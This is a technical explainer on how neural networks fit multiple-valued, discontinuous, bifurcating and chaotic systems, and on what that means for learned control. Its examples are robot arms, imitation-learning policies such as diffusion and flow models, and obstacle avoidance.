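# Why neural networks struggle with multiple-valued, discontinuous, catastrophic and chaotic systems, and what this means for safe control

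## The four kinds of difficult behaviour and how a network fits them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable coefficients, called weights. A training algorithm compares the network's outputs with recorded examples and changes the weights in small steps to reduce the mismatch. Engineers and scientists use neural networks to predict the behaviour of physical systems, from robots to the atmosphere, and to control some of them. Networks do this well when a small change in the situation changes the correct answer only slightly. They are much less reliable when one situation has several correct answers, when behaviour jumps, when a small change in conditions tips a system into another state, and when tiny errors grow exponentially.

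A heated house supplies most of the vocabulary. Its state is the set of numbers that fixes what it will do next, given its inputs: say, the temperature of the air and the temperature of the walls. (Air temperature alone is not enough, since a room with cold walls cools faster than one with warm walls.) The state space is the set of all states the house can be in, here a plane with one axis for each temperature. The boiler's power is the input, or command. The dynamics are the rule f that turns the present state x and command u into the next state:

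x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

A controller, or policy, is a rule π that turns the measured state into a command, u(t) = π(x(t)). The controller and the house form a closed loop, in which each acts on the other at every step. Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, writes the system in continuous time as dx/dt = f(x, u), which becomes dx/dt = f(x, k(x)) once a feedback rule k supplies the command. The closed loop is a system with its own dynamics, so it can be unstable even if the house would settle without a controller.

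A thermostat switches the boiler on below 19 degrees and off above 21, and in between it leaves the boiler as it was. This is hysteresis switching, in which a rule keeps its last choice until the input has moved by a clear margin.

A network can serve as a learned model or as a learned controller. A learned model predicts the next state from the present state and command, which is useful for forecasting and for trying out commands before sending one. A learned controller issues the command itself. A bad forecast does no damage until somebody acts on it, but a bad command changes the temperature of the house and therefore the next measurement the controller receives. A careful owner might therefore add a plain frost thermostat that takes over whenever the pipes come close to freezing, whatever the network commands. Engineers call this combination of a monitor and a simple, trusted fallback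 run-time assurance.

### The four difficulties

A problem is multiple-valued when one input has several correct outputs. For example, a number whose square is 4 can be 2 or −2. Squaring a number gives a single result, and the ambiguity appears only when we reverse the operation. Inverse problems, which reason from a desired effect to a cause, are often multiple-valued.

At a discontinuity, an arbitrarily small change in the input makes the output jump by a finite amount. In *Learning piecewise-smooth dynamical systems*, Murari, Budd and colleagues (2026) give the example of a heavy box on a floor, which resists a growing push and then suddenly slides. They study systems whose dynamics are smooth inside separate regions of state space but may jump at the flat boundaries between them. Friction produces such systems, and some models of the ice ages have the same structure.

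The fold needs a little more preparation. An attractor is a state, or set of states, that a system settles into, and its basin is the set of starting states that lead there. A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of a system's resting states or cycles as some condition varies. In a fold, a stable state vanishes altogether. The standard example is

dx/dt = r + x − x³

where r is the outside condition. At r = 0 the system can rest at −1, 0 or 1. The two outer states are stable, and 0 is the unstable divide between their basins. Suppose the system sits at −1 and r rises slowly. The resting state creeps upwards until, at r = 0.385, it meets the unstable one at x = −0.577 and both disappear. (Resting states satisfy r = x³ − x, and that curve turns at x = ±1/√3, where r = ∓0.385.) With nothing left to hold it, the system runs up to about 1.155. Lowering r slightly does not bring it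 back. It returns only after r has fallen below −0.385, where the upper state vanishes in its turn. Mathematicians also call the fold a catastrophe, in a technical sense that includes harmless cases.

Chaos is bounded, deterministic behaviour in which nearby states separate exponentially on average. A small gap d grows roughly as d·e^(λt), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the average rate of separation and is positive in chaos. The rule x → 4x(1 − x), applied repeatedly to a number between 0 and 1, typically has λ = ln 2 per step, so small gaps double on average. An error of one part in a billion grows to the size of the whole range after about thirty steps. The rule is nevertheless continuous and gives exactly one output for each input.

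### What the approximation theorem guarantees

The usual reason for expecting networks to cope with almost any system is the universal approximation theorem, of which Berzal (2026), in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, collects the main versions. Take a network with a single hidden layer,

G(x) = Σ αⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by weights wⱼ, adds an offset bⱼ and passes the sum through a fixed curve σ. The network's output G(x) is a weighted sum of the results. George Cybenko proved that if σ is S-shaped, then for any continuous function f on the unit cube and any tolerance ε > 0, some network of this form satisfies |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every point x of the cube. Ken-ichi Funahashi independently reached a similar result. Leshno later showed that a continuous curve σ works if and only if it is not a polynomial. The curves that work include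 ReLU, the function max(0, z), which many current networks use.

Uniform accuracy, a tolerance that holds at every point, is a strong guarantee, but it requires f to be continuous and the inputs to stay within a bounded set. The theorem also proves only that a suitable network exists. As Berzal points out, it doesn't give the number of units needed for a given accuracy. Nor does it guarantee that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, will find the right weights, or that a network trained on finite data will do well on new data. Andrew Barron showed that the average error can shrink like 1/√H with H hidden units, but only for functions whose high-frequency components die away fast enough, which excludes functions with a jump.

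Uniform accuracy in the dynamics also doesn't guarantee accurate long-run behaviour, as the fold shows. At r = 0.38, just below the critical value, the true system can rest at about −0.63. A learned model whose rate of change is too high by a constant 0.01 behaves like the true system at r = 0.39, which has no lower resting state. A prediction that starts at −0.63 therefore drifts away and ends near 1.16, so an error of 0.01 in the rate produces an error of about 1.8 in the final state. A more accurate model would have the same problem, but only at values of r closer to the critical value.

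### Squared error and the average answer

Most networks that predict continuous quantities learn by minimising the squared difference between output and target. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, worked out what this does when targets vary for the same input. Fix an input x, let t be the targets that occur with it, and let m be their average. For any output y, write y − t as (y − m) + (m − t) and square. The cross term averages to zero, because the deviations m − t cancel, which leaves

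average of (y − t)² = (y − m)² + variance of t

Training can shrink only the other term, which is zero when y = m, because the variance doesn't depend on the network's output. With plenty of data and a flexible network, the output is therefore the average of the targets for that input.

The average is the right output when the data are noisy measurements of a single true value, but it is useless for the square root of 4. If 2 and −2 appear equally often in the data, the trained network outputs 0, whose square is 0. If 2 appears three times as often as −2, the network outputs 1, which is also wrong and depends on how the data happened to be collected. As Bishop pointed out, the average of several correct values need not be correct. Collecting more data or enlarging the network only brings the output closer to that average.

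The problem comes from asking the network for one number. Bishop notes that when the network has to sort inputs into classes, the averages are the class probabilities, which are the right basis for a decision.

Averaging also affects how a network fits jumps. Near a boundary, a slightly noisy sensor will give the same reading for a box that is about to slide and for one that is not. The data then contain both outcomes for one measured input, and a network trained with squared error predicts a value between them.

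### What a jump costs a continuous function

Even with noise-free data, a network built from continuous units has a minimum worst-case error at a jump, because the network is itself a continuous function. Let the target have the value a just to the left of a point c and a + J just to the right, and let g be any continuous function. Close to c, g is nearly equal to g(c) on both sides, so its error is about |g(c) − a| on the left and |g(c) − a − J| on the right. These errors sum to at least J, so one of them is at least J/2. The best g can do near c is to pass through the middle of the jump, with an error of about J/2 on each side.

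Kratsios and Zamanlooy (2020), in *Learning Sub-Patterns in Piecewise Continuous Functions*, state that continuous networks can make the average error on a discontinuous target arbitrarily small, but not the worst-case error. The fit is poor where the pieces of the target meet.

How wide is that region? The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change, in other words its steepest slope. Let the target be flat on each side of the jump, and let the network err by at most e outside a transition strip. Across the strip its output must rise from at most a + e to at least a + J − e, a climb of J − 2e or more. With slope L at most, the strip is at least

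(J − 2e)/L

wide. For a jump of height 2, a tolerance of 0.1 and a slope of 50, that gives 1.8/50 = 0.036. To halve the strip one has to double L, and steepness has a price of its own. With L = 50, a sensor error of 0.01 can move the output by 0.5.

A network can include a real jump, for instance a unit that switches from 0 to 1 at a threshold, but gradient descent can't train such a unit because its slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. Kratsios and Zamanlooy avoid this problem by training one network to decide which piece of the function an input belongs to and others to fit the pieces, and only then joining them with a switch. Murari and colleagues first locate the boundaries from sudden changes of velocity in the recorded motion, then train a network that can jump only at those boundaries.

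Both remedies depend on finding the boundary. Murari and colleagues remark that a misplaced boundary misplaces the jump, however well the network has learned the motion on either side. Between the true and the assumed boundary, the error is the full J, twice the minimum for a continuous network. Finite data always leave some such region, since a jump may lie anywhere between two neighbouring samples. In an experiment in *SUPN* (2025), a paper on polynomial networks, an ordinary deep network passed through every training point and still missed the target by as much as 4 near a discontinuity.

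### Why training ends at smooth fits

Infinitely many curves can join two samples on either side of a jump and fit the data equally well. Drawing on earlier work, *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* (Parmar, Halm and Posa, 2021) argues that deep learning tends to select the smoothest one. The paper attributes this to a bias of gradient descent and to common regularisers, which are additions to the training procedure designed to discourage complicated fits.

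A single unit shows how this can happen. Suppose its output is 2σ(wx) − 1, where σ is the standard S-curve, so the output rises from −1 to 1 around x = 0. Its steepest slope is w/2, so a slope of 50 needs a weight of 100. Weights usually start small, and training changes them in small steps. Weight decay, one of the regularisers that Parmar and colleagues name, adds a penalty proportional to the square of each weight, and spectral normalisation directly limits the steepness of each layer. A deep network can reach the same slope with smaller weights because slopes multiply from layer to layer, but training must still move those weights away from their starting values.

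This smoothness is usually helpful. A smooth curve through noisy points is usually a better guess than a jagged one, which is largely why networks perform well on new inputs. Smoothness becomes a problem when the true function is steep or discontinuous, particularly where data are sparse. Pfrommer, Halm and Posa (2020) observe in *ContactNets* that the abrupt changes in contact dynamics, such as when a foot strikes the ground or a hand closes on an object, are also the ones that matter most for walking and grasping. In simulations by Parmar and colleagues, making the contact stiffer was enough on its own to degrade learning.

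### How errors compound

A learned model usually predicts one short step. A longer prediction, called a rollout, is made by feeding each output back in as the next input. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) separates two sources of error in rollouts. The model is imperfect, and from the second step on its input is also wrong. That input may be a state that could never occur in the real system and was therefore never covered in training.

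Let the one-step error be at most ε along the true path, and let L now be the Lipschitz constant of the learned model from one state to the next. At each step the existing gap stretches by a factor of at most L, and a fresh error of up to ε joins it. After H steps the total is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same exponential growth law. How large the gap can get depends heavily on L. With ε = 0.001, L = 0.9 keeps the gap below 0.01 for any number of steps. After fifty steps, the gap can reach 0.05 if L = 1 and 1.16 if L = 1.1.

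These are upper limits, and the errors in real rollouts are often smaller. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) trained networks on simulated linear systems that were stable when a number they set was below 1 and unstable when it was above 1. For clearly stable systems, the prediction error soon levelled off. It became much worse as the number approached 1, and beyond 1 it grew too fast to plot. Across all their experiments, the dynamics of the system mattered more than the choice of network or training method.

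Training cannot stop errors from growing in a chaotic system, because an accurate model must reproduce the stretching that amplifies them. For the rule x → 4x(1 − x), the steepest slope is 4, but errors grow on average by a factor of 2 per step. Cutting the one-step error to a tenth therefore keeps predictions useful for only ln 10/ln 2 ≈ 3.3 more steps.

Something similar happens in a closed loop, where the physical system takes the place of the model's output. Suppose a network learns to heat the house from records of an expert's settings. Its small mistakes let the house drift into states that the expert never allowed. The records contain little information about the right setting there, so the next mistake is larger. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in some systems, any smooth, deterministic imitator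 that learns only from demonstrations ends up with a larger error than it has on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This happens even though disturbances in these systems die out exponentially fast, both without control and under a smooth, deterministic expert.

The proof assumes that the learner does not know the dynamics. It uses two systems, each with its own expert, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it faces. A controller that copies the expert of one system would destabilise the other. Sending no command would be safe in both, since both are stable, but it would not imitate either expert. In a simulation of such a system, zero commands and even random ones did worse than the learned controllers at first but better in the long run, because their errors did not accumulate.

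The result concerns the worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues show that controllers can avoid it if they are not smooth, if they commit to several commands in advance, or if they choose commands at random in a way that depends on the state. Plain copying also works if the demonstrations spread widely enough over the state space. If the system is unstable by itself, however, no method can succeed in the worst case from demonstrations alone.

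### Small average errors and thin sets of bad states

Researchers commonly judge a network by its average error on test data, but this average can be small even when the error is large in some places. For example, a target on the interval from −1 to 1 might equal −1 for negative x and 1 for positive x, and a network might match it exactly except for a straight ramp of slope 50 through the middle. The ramp is 0.04 wide, and the whole interval is 2 wide. The error averages 0.5 on the ramp and therefore only 0.01 over the whole interval, but it approaches 1 next to the jump.

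A network can have a small average error and a much larger worst error even when its target has no jumps. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network on 1,000 samples of a smooth, wavy curve. The average error was 0.0028 and the largest was 0.19, about 68 times as large. They also proved that guaranteeing a small error everywhere can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of inputs and layers, even when the target is itself a network of known architecture. With 15 inputs, seven layers, weights of at most 2 and a tolerance of about 0.001, the number of samples needed exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe. Achieving a small average error takes far fewer samples. The bound is for a method that must work for every network in the class, so knowing more about the particular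 target can make the task much easier.

Test points drawn at random will rarely fall in a thin strip, but a moving system may spend a long time there. Murari and colleagues describe a simple oscillator with position q and velocity p, where dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q + sign(1 − p). The value of dp/dt jumps at the line p = 1. Where q is between −1 and 1, the motion on both sides is towards this line, so a trajectory that reaches it slides along it. If a network replaces the jump with a ramp of slope 50, its rate of change is wrong by up to 1 during the slide. The predicted path still stays within about 0.02 of the line, because the motion on both sides carries it back.

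Where the two sides push states away from the boundary, nothing corrects an error in the path. Two states on opposite sides move apart however close together they start, so a model that places the boundary 0.01 too far to one side will predict the wrong direction for states between the true boundary and the modelled one.

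## A robot arm with two correct answers

Consider a robot arm that moves in a plane and has two links of length 1, with a shoulder joint at the origin and an elbow between the links. Let θ₁ be the angle of the first link above the horizontal and θ₂ the bend at the elbow, measured from the direction of the first link. The hand is then at

x = cos θ₁ + cos(θ₁ + θ₂), y = sin θ₁ + sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

Each pair of angles gives one hand position. The inverse problem, finding angles that put the hand on a target, is multiple-valued. For the target (1, 1), the pair (0°, 90°) works, with the first link flat and the second pointing straight up. The pair (90°, −90°) also works, with the first link upright and the second pointing to the right.

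If a network trains with squared error on data that contain both solutions equally often, its output approaches their average, (45, 0). This straightens the arm and puts the hand at (1.41, 1.41), which is 0.59 from the target. For a target at distance d from the shoulder, the two solutions bend the elbow by ±β, where d = 2cos(β/2). Their average is always a straight arm pointing at the target, so the hand overshoots by 2 − d. At d = 0.5, it misses by 1.5.

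An engineer can avoid this by deleting every example with a negative elbow angle. The remaining data have one answer per target, so an ordinary network can learn them. But *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) points out that an obstacle or a joint limit may rule out the solution that was kept. For example, a post at (1, 0) blocks the elbow in the solution (0, 90) but not in (90, −90). The arm also can't move from one solution to the other while its hand stays on the target, because the two solutions merge only when the arm is fully stretched or fully folded.

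### Learning through a forward model

Jordan and Rumelhart (1992) proposed training the inverse through a model of the forward problem. One network, the forward model, learns to predict the hand position from the joint angles. This problem has a single answer, so squared error works well. A second network outputs angles for a target, and the forward model predicts where those angles would put the hand. Training adjusts only the second network, to shrink the distance between the predicted hand position and the target. It never compares the network's angles with recorded ones, so it doesn't push the network toward an average of the recorded angles.

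Gradient descent starting exactly at the average, (45, 0), would not move. The error there points outwards along the arm, while a small turn of either joint moves the hand sideways, so the slope of the error with respect to both angles is zero. But the point is unstable. If the elbow bends slightly in either direction while the hand stays on the same line from the shoulder, the hand moves closer to the target, and training continues towards the corresponding solution.

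The network's starting weights thus determine which solution it learns, and the solution may differ between targets. If a continuous network bends the elbow one way for some targets and the other way for others, the bend must pass through zero somewhere in between, where the arm is straight and misses the target. Errors in the forward model also carry over to the second network, which learns to bring the predicted hand position, not the real one, to the target.

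### Predicting several answers with probabilities

Bishop's mixture density network keeps all the solutions. For each target y, the network outputs the parameters of a probability distribution over the answers θ:

p(θ | y) = Σ πₖ(y) N(θ; μₖ(y), σₖ(y)²)

Here N is a bell curve with centre μₖ and width σₖ, and the weights πₖ are positive and sum to 1. Training maximises the probability that the network assigns to the recorded answers. With a single bell curve of fixed width, this is the same as minimising squared error, so the network again predicts the average. With two curves, the network can place one at (0, 90) and the other at (90, −90), give each a weight of a half, and make both narrow.

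The robot still needs one command. The mean of the whole distribution is again (45, 0), so the controller must take the centre of one curve, such as the one with the larger weight. When two weights are nearly equal, a small movement of the target can reverse their order and make the arm switch elbow positions mid-motion, unless the controller uses hysteresis. The designer also has to provide enough curves in advance.

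### What one hidden layer cannot do

The designer adds this jump after the network, by choosing the larger weight. Sontag (1992), in *Feedback stabilization using two-hidden-layer nets*, asked what a network needs to make such jumps itself. He studied threshold units, which output 0 or 1 depending on the sign of a weighted sum. He distinguished direct problems, where the network approximates a continuous function, from inverse problems, where it approximates a one-sided inverse of a continuous function F. A one-sided inverse here is a function g with F(g(y)) = y for every target y, and it may have to jump even though F is continuous.

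Sontag's *Analysis and Regulation of Nonlinear Systems* gives a theorem about control. It applies to smooth systems x(t+1) = P(x(t), u(t)) that have a resting state which a linear controller can stabilise locally, and in which some sequence of commands leads from every state towards rest. For any closed and bounded set of starting states, a threshold network with two hidden layers can bring such a system to rest from every state in the set, but for some of these systems no network with one hidden layer can. Sontag's example for inverse kinematics is an arm with four links, in which disturbances move the first two joints and the controller must set the last two so that the tip reaches its target. With certain link lengths and joint limits, a network with two hidden layers can solve this problem but one with a single hidden layer cannot.

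This does not contradict the universal approximation theorem, which needs only one hidden layer, and the geometry of threshold units explains why. With two inputs, each unit in the first layer switches along a straight line that runs across the whole plane. The output of a single-hidden-layer network is a weighted sum of these units, so its jump across a given line has the same height all along the line. It cannot jump by 180 degrees on one stretch of the line and be continuous further along. A second hidden layer removes this restriction. If h₁, h₂ and h₃ are three first-layer outputs, a unit that switches on when h₁ + h₂ + h₃ > 2.5 is active only where all three equal 1. That region can be the inside of a triangle, in which case the unit's jumps stop at the corners.

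One hidden layer can imitate a jump of limited length with a steep staircase of many small steps. More units make the staircase narrower and its steps finer, but its outputs still pass through the values between the two correct answers, and those values are wrong for the arm. This is why Sontag says the difference does not come from numerical accuracy or the number of units. The stated aim of the conference version, Sontag (1991), *Feedback Stabilization Using Two-Hidden-Layer Nets*, is to explore the limits of network architectures, not to propose a practical method.

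### Robots that imitate people

Conflicting answers also appear when a robot learns from human demonstrations. In behavioural cloning, a network trains on recorded pairs of observations and human actions. One person may pick up a cup by its handle and another by its rim, and the camera image doesn't determine which grip to use. Roboticists call each separate group of valid actions a mode, and they call having several modes multimodality. Datres and colleagues used regression to train a controller to output a single action sequence in four simulated navigation tasks with between 2 and 16 routes. The controller followed the average of the routes and never succeeded.

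An implicit policy, introduced to robot imitation by Florence and colleagues (2022), represents several actions through an energy function. The network takes an observation o and a candidate action a and outputs one number, E(o, a), which should be low for good actions. The controller searches for the action with the lowest energy. For example, let

E(o, a) = (a² − 1)² − o·a

At o = 0, the energy E has two equally low minima, at −1 and 1. The lowest point is near 1 when o is slightly positive and near −1 when o is slightly negative, so the chosen action jumps at o = 0 even though E is smooth. The drawback is that the controller must search for the lowest point at every control step.

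Diffusion policies, which Chi and colleagues brought to robotics in 2023, start from random noise and turn it into an action in several steps. Flow policies are a close relative with simpler equations, which Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, set out. In training, the computer draws a noise value z from a standard bell curve and a time t between 0 and 1, and mixes the noise with a recorded action a:

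I = ta + (1 − t)z

The network takes the observation, I, and t as inputs and learns with squared error to output a − z, the direction from the noise to the action. To act, the controller draws a fresh z and follows the predicted directions from t = 0 to t = 1, taking nine steps in most of Pan and colleagues' experiments.

Jia, An and colleagues (2026) note in *MARS Policy* that squared error averages here too, because different pairs of noise and action can produce the same mixture. The random start allows several answers. Suppose the valid actions, −1 and 1, are equally common. Given a mixed value x at time t, the average of the actions that could have produced it is tanh(tx/(1 − t)²). At t = 0 that average is 0, the useless compromise. As t approaches 1, it tends to 1 for positive x and to −1 for negative x. Positive starting noise therefore ends at 1 and negative noise at −1.

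### The gap between the answers

In this example, the ideal map from noise to action jumps at z = 0. A trained network run for a finite number of steps gives a continuous map, and a continuous map that produces both −1 and 1 must also produce every value between them. It matters how often the map produces these intermediate actions, and Datres and colleagues find that this is controlled by its Lipschitz constant L, here the largest change in action per unit change in noise.

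The two elbow angles for the target (1, 1) are 180 degrees apart. If the map changes the elbow angle by at most 1,800 degrees per unit of noise, moving from one answer to the other takes an interval of noise at least 0.1 wide. The bell curve is about 0.4 high at its centre, so if both answers are equally likely, about 4% of the commands fall in between. Reducing this to 1% requires a slope of about 7,200 degrees per unit. Adding more noise variables doesn't help, because any two equally likely regions of noise the same distance apart have at least as much probability between them as in the one-variable case.

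Datres and colleagues also bound the number N of modes that each receive a probability above τ. If neighbouring modes are at least Δ apart, then

N ≤ 1 + c(τ)·L/Δ, where c(τ) = 2(√(2π)·|Φ⁻¹(τ)| + 1)/(√(2π)·τ)

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative probability. The bound is loose. For τ = 0.01, c is about 545, so sixteen modes need a ratio L/Δ of only about 0.03.

In the navigation experiments, the outputs between modes were more informative. On two tasks, the measured ratio was 7.9 and 17.7, almost no interpolated noise values led to invalid routes, and the flow controller succeeded in 100% and 99% of attempts. On the other two, the ratio was 2.63 and 1.67, about half of the interpolated values led to invalid routes, and success fell to 47% and 41%. The slope may not be the only reason for the difference, because the last two tasks had sixteen routes each, while the first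 two had two and four. The controllers committed to all sixty actions after seeing one image at the start, so they could not correct a bad draw.

Limiting a network's slope to make it more stable therefore also makes it harder to keep several answers apart. A similar conflict affects policies that store the choice of mode in a hidden code. To distinguish K equally likely modes, the code must carry log₂ K bits about the action, which is one bit for two modes. Training usually penalises this information with a weight β, and Datres and colleagues show that the code can retain at most a constant divided by β. They judge that the default β = 10 in ACT, a widely used policy of this kind, will probably leave only one mode.

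### Do diffusion policies succeed because of multimodality?

Diffusion and flow policies have beaten regression in many robotics papers, and researchers usually credited their ability to represent several modes. Pan and colleagues tested this explanation on 28 common benchmarks. To compare the methods fairly, they gave regression the same networks as the flow policies and fixed the noise and time inputs at zero. The two performed about equally on most benchmarks. Flow led by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that require high precision, such as Tool-Hang, where the robot inserts a part to assemble a frame and hangs a tool on it.

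Flow did better on some tasks, but not on those with an obvious choice of routes. In Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block and can go round it on either side. Pan and colleagues placed the robot on the block's axis of symmetry and drew many actions from the trained flow policy. All of them went to the same side. They also replaced the randomly sampled action with the mean of 64 samples. Averaging like this would have straightened the two-link arm and made it miss its target, but here success fell only from 97% to 95% on Push-T, from 99% to 97% on a kitchen task and from 80% to 76% on Tool-Hang.

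Their explanation is that demonstrations are sparse compared with the number of possible observations. Two people rarely take conflicting actions from almost the same observation, so a network trained by regression can fit both actions with a function that changes steeply between them. On Push-T, the kitchen task and Tool-Hang, they found that the regression policies' actions changed more steeply with the observation than the flow policies' actions did. They also proved that when there is only one mode per observation, extra flow steps cannot increase this steepness without limit.

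One experiment by Pan and colleagues supports the multimodality explanation more than they suggest. They recorded new Tool-Hang demonstrations from a flow policy with its noise fixed at zero, so that each observation had exactly one action. With these demonstrations, regression's success rate rose from 58% to 64%, and flow's fell from 78% to 72%. They stress that flow still won and call the narrowing of the gap slight, but it shrank from 20 points to 8. Multiple modes may therefore matter on this task, though the experiment does not show that removing them caused the 12-point drop, because human demonstrations also differ from a policy's in other ways, such as pauses of varying length.

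To find out what accounts for the rest, Pan and colleagues built a two-step policy that does not model a distribution of actions. It makes a first guess, multiplies it by 0.9 and feeds it back into the same network for correction. In training, the network must predict the recorded action a both from a blank input and from 0.9a + 0.1z, where z is random noise. This policy roughly matched flow's performance, using two network evaluations instead of nine. Adding noise without the correction step gave no improvement over regression, and the correction step without noise did worse. Training with noise apparently helps the network learn to correct imperfect first guesses.

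The policies had similar errors on held-out demonstrations. But when Pan and colleagues disturbed the robot so that it left the demonstrated path, the actions of the flow and two-step policies stayed closer to combinations of what experts had done nearby. They call this manifold adherence and think it helps most in precise tasks, but they do not know why the two-step training produces it.

The study covers flow policies trained by behavioural cloning. It leaves open whether the same holds for large-scale pretraining, training with rewards or long-horizon planning. It also leaves open the question of multimodality in multi-task data.

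### What the 2026 papers add

Datres and colleagues grouped similar observations in each dataset, counted the clusters, or modes, among the actions that followed, and averaged the counts. The average was between 1.00 and 1.07 modes for Push-T, LIBERO and Meta-World, three standard benchmarks, and at most 1.23 for the kitchen task. Regression was competitive on the simulated benchmarks, as in Pan and colleagues' experiments.

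The result was different on a surgical robot that could grasp tissue in two ways. The estimate rose to 2.27 for sequences of 30 actions, and regression averaged the two grasps and failed every time. One of the generative policies lost a mode during training but still succeeded in 85% of attempts, because committing to one valid grasp was enough to complete the task. The two papers are therefore compatible. Most benchmarks contain too little conflict for averaging to matter, but averaging can cause failure when the conflict is substantial.

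But an average over a whole dataset can hide rare decision points. If one observation in twenty has two correct answers and the rest have one, the average is only 1.05. Jia and colleagues designed their MARS policy for this situation. It starts from a blend of random noise and the robot's recent actions, in a proportion chosen by a small network. Training penalizes the network if the starting points are less varied than the actions that followed similar histories in the data. The policy therefore keeps noise at decision points and reduces it where the next action is clear. In four real-world tasks, Jia and colleagues report an average success rate 16.67% higher than for ordinary flow matching, and 83.20% less computing delay.

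In *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026) note that when a robot has learned several behaviours, further training with rewards often leaves only the one that earns the most. They add a second controller that chooses the noise according to a code, and a classifier that predicts the code from the states the robot visits. The robot receives extra reward when the classifier is correct, which keeps the behaviours distinct. The researchers measure diversity in visited states because different joint angles can produce almost the same hand motion, and such variety makes no difference to the task.

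### Imitation can fail with only one correct answer

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that error grows exponentially for smooth imitators. This supports one of Pan and colleagues' points, that an expert with a single action in each state can still be hard to imitate. The proof assumes that the system is stable in a strict sense. If two runs start from different states and receive different commands, the gap between them after t steps is at most Cρᵗ times the initial gap, plus the command differences, each shrinking by the factor ρ < 1 for every step since it occurred.

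The learner has only recorded demonstrations of H steps each. Its controller must choose each command from the current state alone, and the average command must vary smoothly, with slope at most L and curvature at most M. The controller may add noise, but only noise with the same distribution in every state. Under these conditions, some learners achieve an error of order ε on the expert's own states, yet for every learner there is a system on which its cost in operation is at least a constant times

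min(1.05ᴴ·ε, 1/(ML²))

For H = 200, the growth factor is about 17,000. The bound applies even to offline reinforcement learning, which also uses only recorded data. A learner that knew the dynamics could avoid the bound by rejecting every controller that makes the system unstable.

A simplified example from the same paper shows how other kinds of controller escape. Let

x(t+1) = ξρx(t) + u(t)

where ρ is known and greater than 1, but the sign ξ may be 1 or −1. The aim is to keep x near zero. The right command is −ρx if ξ = 1 and ρx if ξ = −1. Their average is zero. With any smooth rule u = kx, the error grows by at least a factor ρ per step for one of the signs. If ρ = 1.5, an initial error of 0.001 can reach about 1 in 17 steps.

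A controller that alternates between −ρx and ρx does much better. One command cancels the error exactly, and if the other comes first, it only triples the error. This controller has to keep track of time. A controller with memory can instead work out ξ from the system's first response and use the correct command from then on.

Tossing a coin at every step to choose between the two commands also works most of the time. An error of 0.001 grows past 1 only after seven wrong tosses in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 128. This noise depends on the state, since the two commands are further apart when x is larger, so the bound for simple controllers doesn't apply. A deterministic controller without memory can also avoid this bound if it isn't smooth. It divides the sizes of x into bands and reverses its sign from one band to the next. A wrong sign pushes the state into a neighbouring band,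 where the sign is right. The bands become ever narrower towards zero, so the controller has infinitely many jumps near zero.

The example is unstable without control. This doesn't conflict with the worst-case result for unstable systems, because the proof of that result requires the number of state variables to grow with the logarithm of H, and the example has only one.

In simulations of the stable system behind the main bound, regression's error on held-out demonstrations fell during training, but it controlled the system less well. Diffusion policies did better, especially when they executed four or eight actions before observing the state again. During such a sequence, the controller cannot react to its own errors, and they die out because the system is naturally stable.

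This may help explain why Pan and colleagues found that committing to action sequences improved both regression and flow policies. The coin-toss mechanism is less likely to explain flow's lead on their benchmarks, because flow did about as well with its noise fixed at zero as with random noise on the three tasks where they compared the two.

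## Steering around an obstacle

A robot arm can often reach a target with its elbow bent either way, and a vehicle can often pass an obstacle on either side. The vehicle's problem is harder in one respect, because its controller chooses a direction again at every step. If the controller keeps switching sides, the vehicle can hit an obstacle it would have missed by keeping to either side.

Sontag illustrates this with a dog trying to reach a stationary cat on the far side of a rectangular obstacle. The dog chooses its direction based only on its current position. From some positions it has to pass on the left and from others on the right, so its direction must jump somewhere in between.

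No continuous rule can work from every starting point. Suppose one did, and it was smooth enough that each starting point led to a single path. Now suppose a dog starts at every point of a loop around the obstacle, and they all follow the rule. The loop moves and changes shape, but it doesn't break, because dogs that start close together stay close together for any fixed length of time. It also never crosses the obstacle. Eventually every dog is near the cat, so the loop has shrunk to a small ring beside the obstacle, which is impossible unless the loop breaks or crosses the obstacle. The argument still holds if the rule also depends on time.

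John Milnor proved the general result that if a continuous rule draws every nearby state to a resting state and keeps it close on the way, the basin of that resting state can be stretched smoothly into the whole of ordinary space. A plane with a rectangle cut out has a hole that no stretching can remove, so it cannot be such a basin. Wang and Tayebi (2024) explain in *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* that a continuous rule among round obstacles leaves at least one unwanted resting point for each obstacle. At best, the rule reaches the target from almost every start, and the exceptions have zero total area.

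### How close to the centre line is too close?

Exceptions with zero area may sound harmless, since a vehicle will almost never start exactly on one. An example with numbers shows why they still matter. A vehicle moves forward at speed 1 towards an obstacle at distance 1, which extends 0.1 to either side of the centre line. Let y be the vehicle's offset from this line, and let it steer away at a sideways speed proportional to the offset:

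dy/dt = L·y

L is the Lipschitz constant of the steering rule. After one unit of time the vehicle arrives at the obstacle with offset y(0)·e^L, so it hits if it started within 0.1·e^(−L) of the centre line. This distance is 0.0135 for L = 2 and 0.0007 for L = 5. Every continuous rule has a band of starting offsets that lead to a collision. The offset on arrival varies continuously with the starting offset and changes from one side of the obstacle to the other, so some starting offset leads to the middle of the obstacle.

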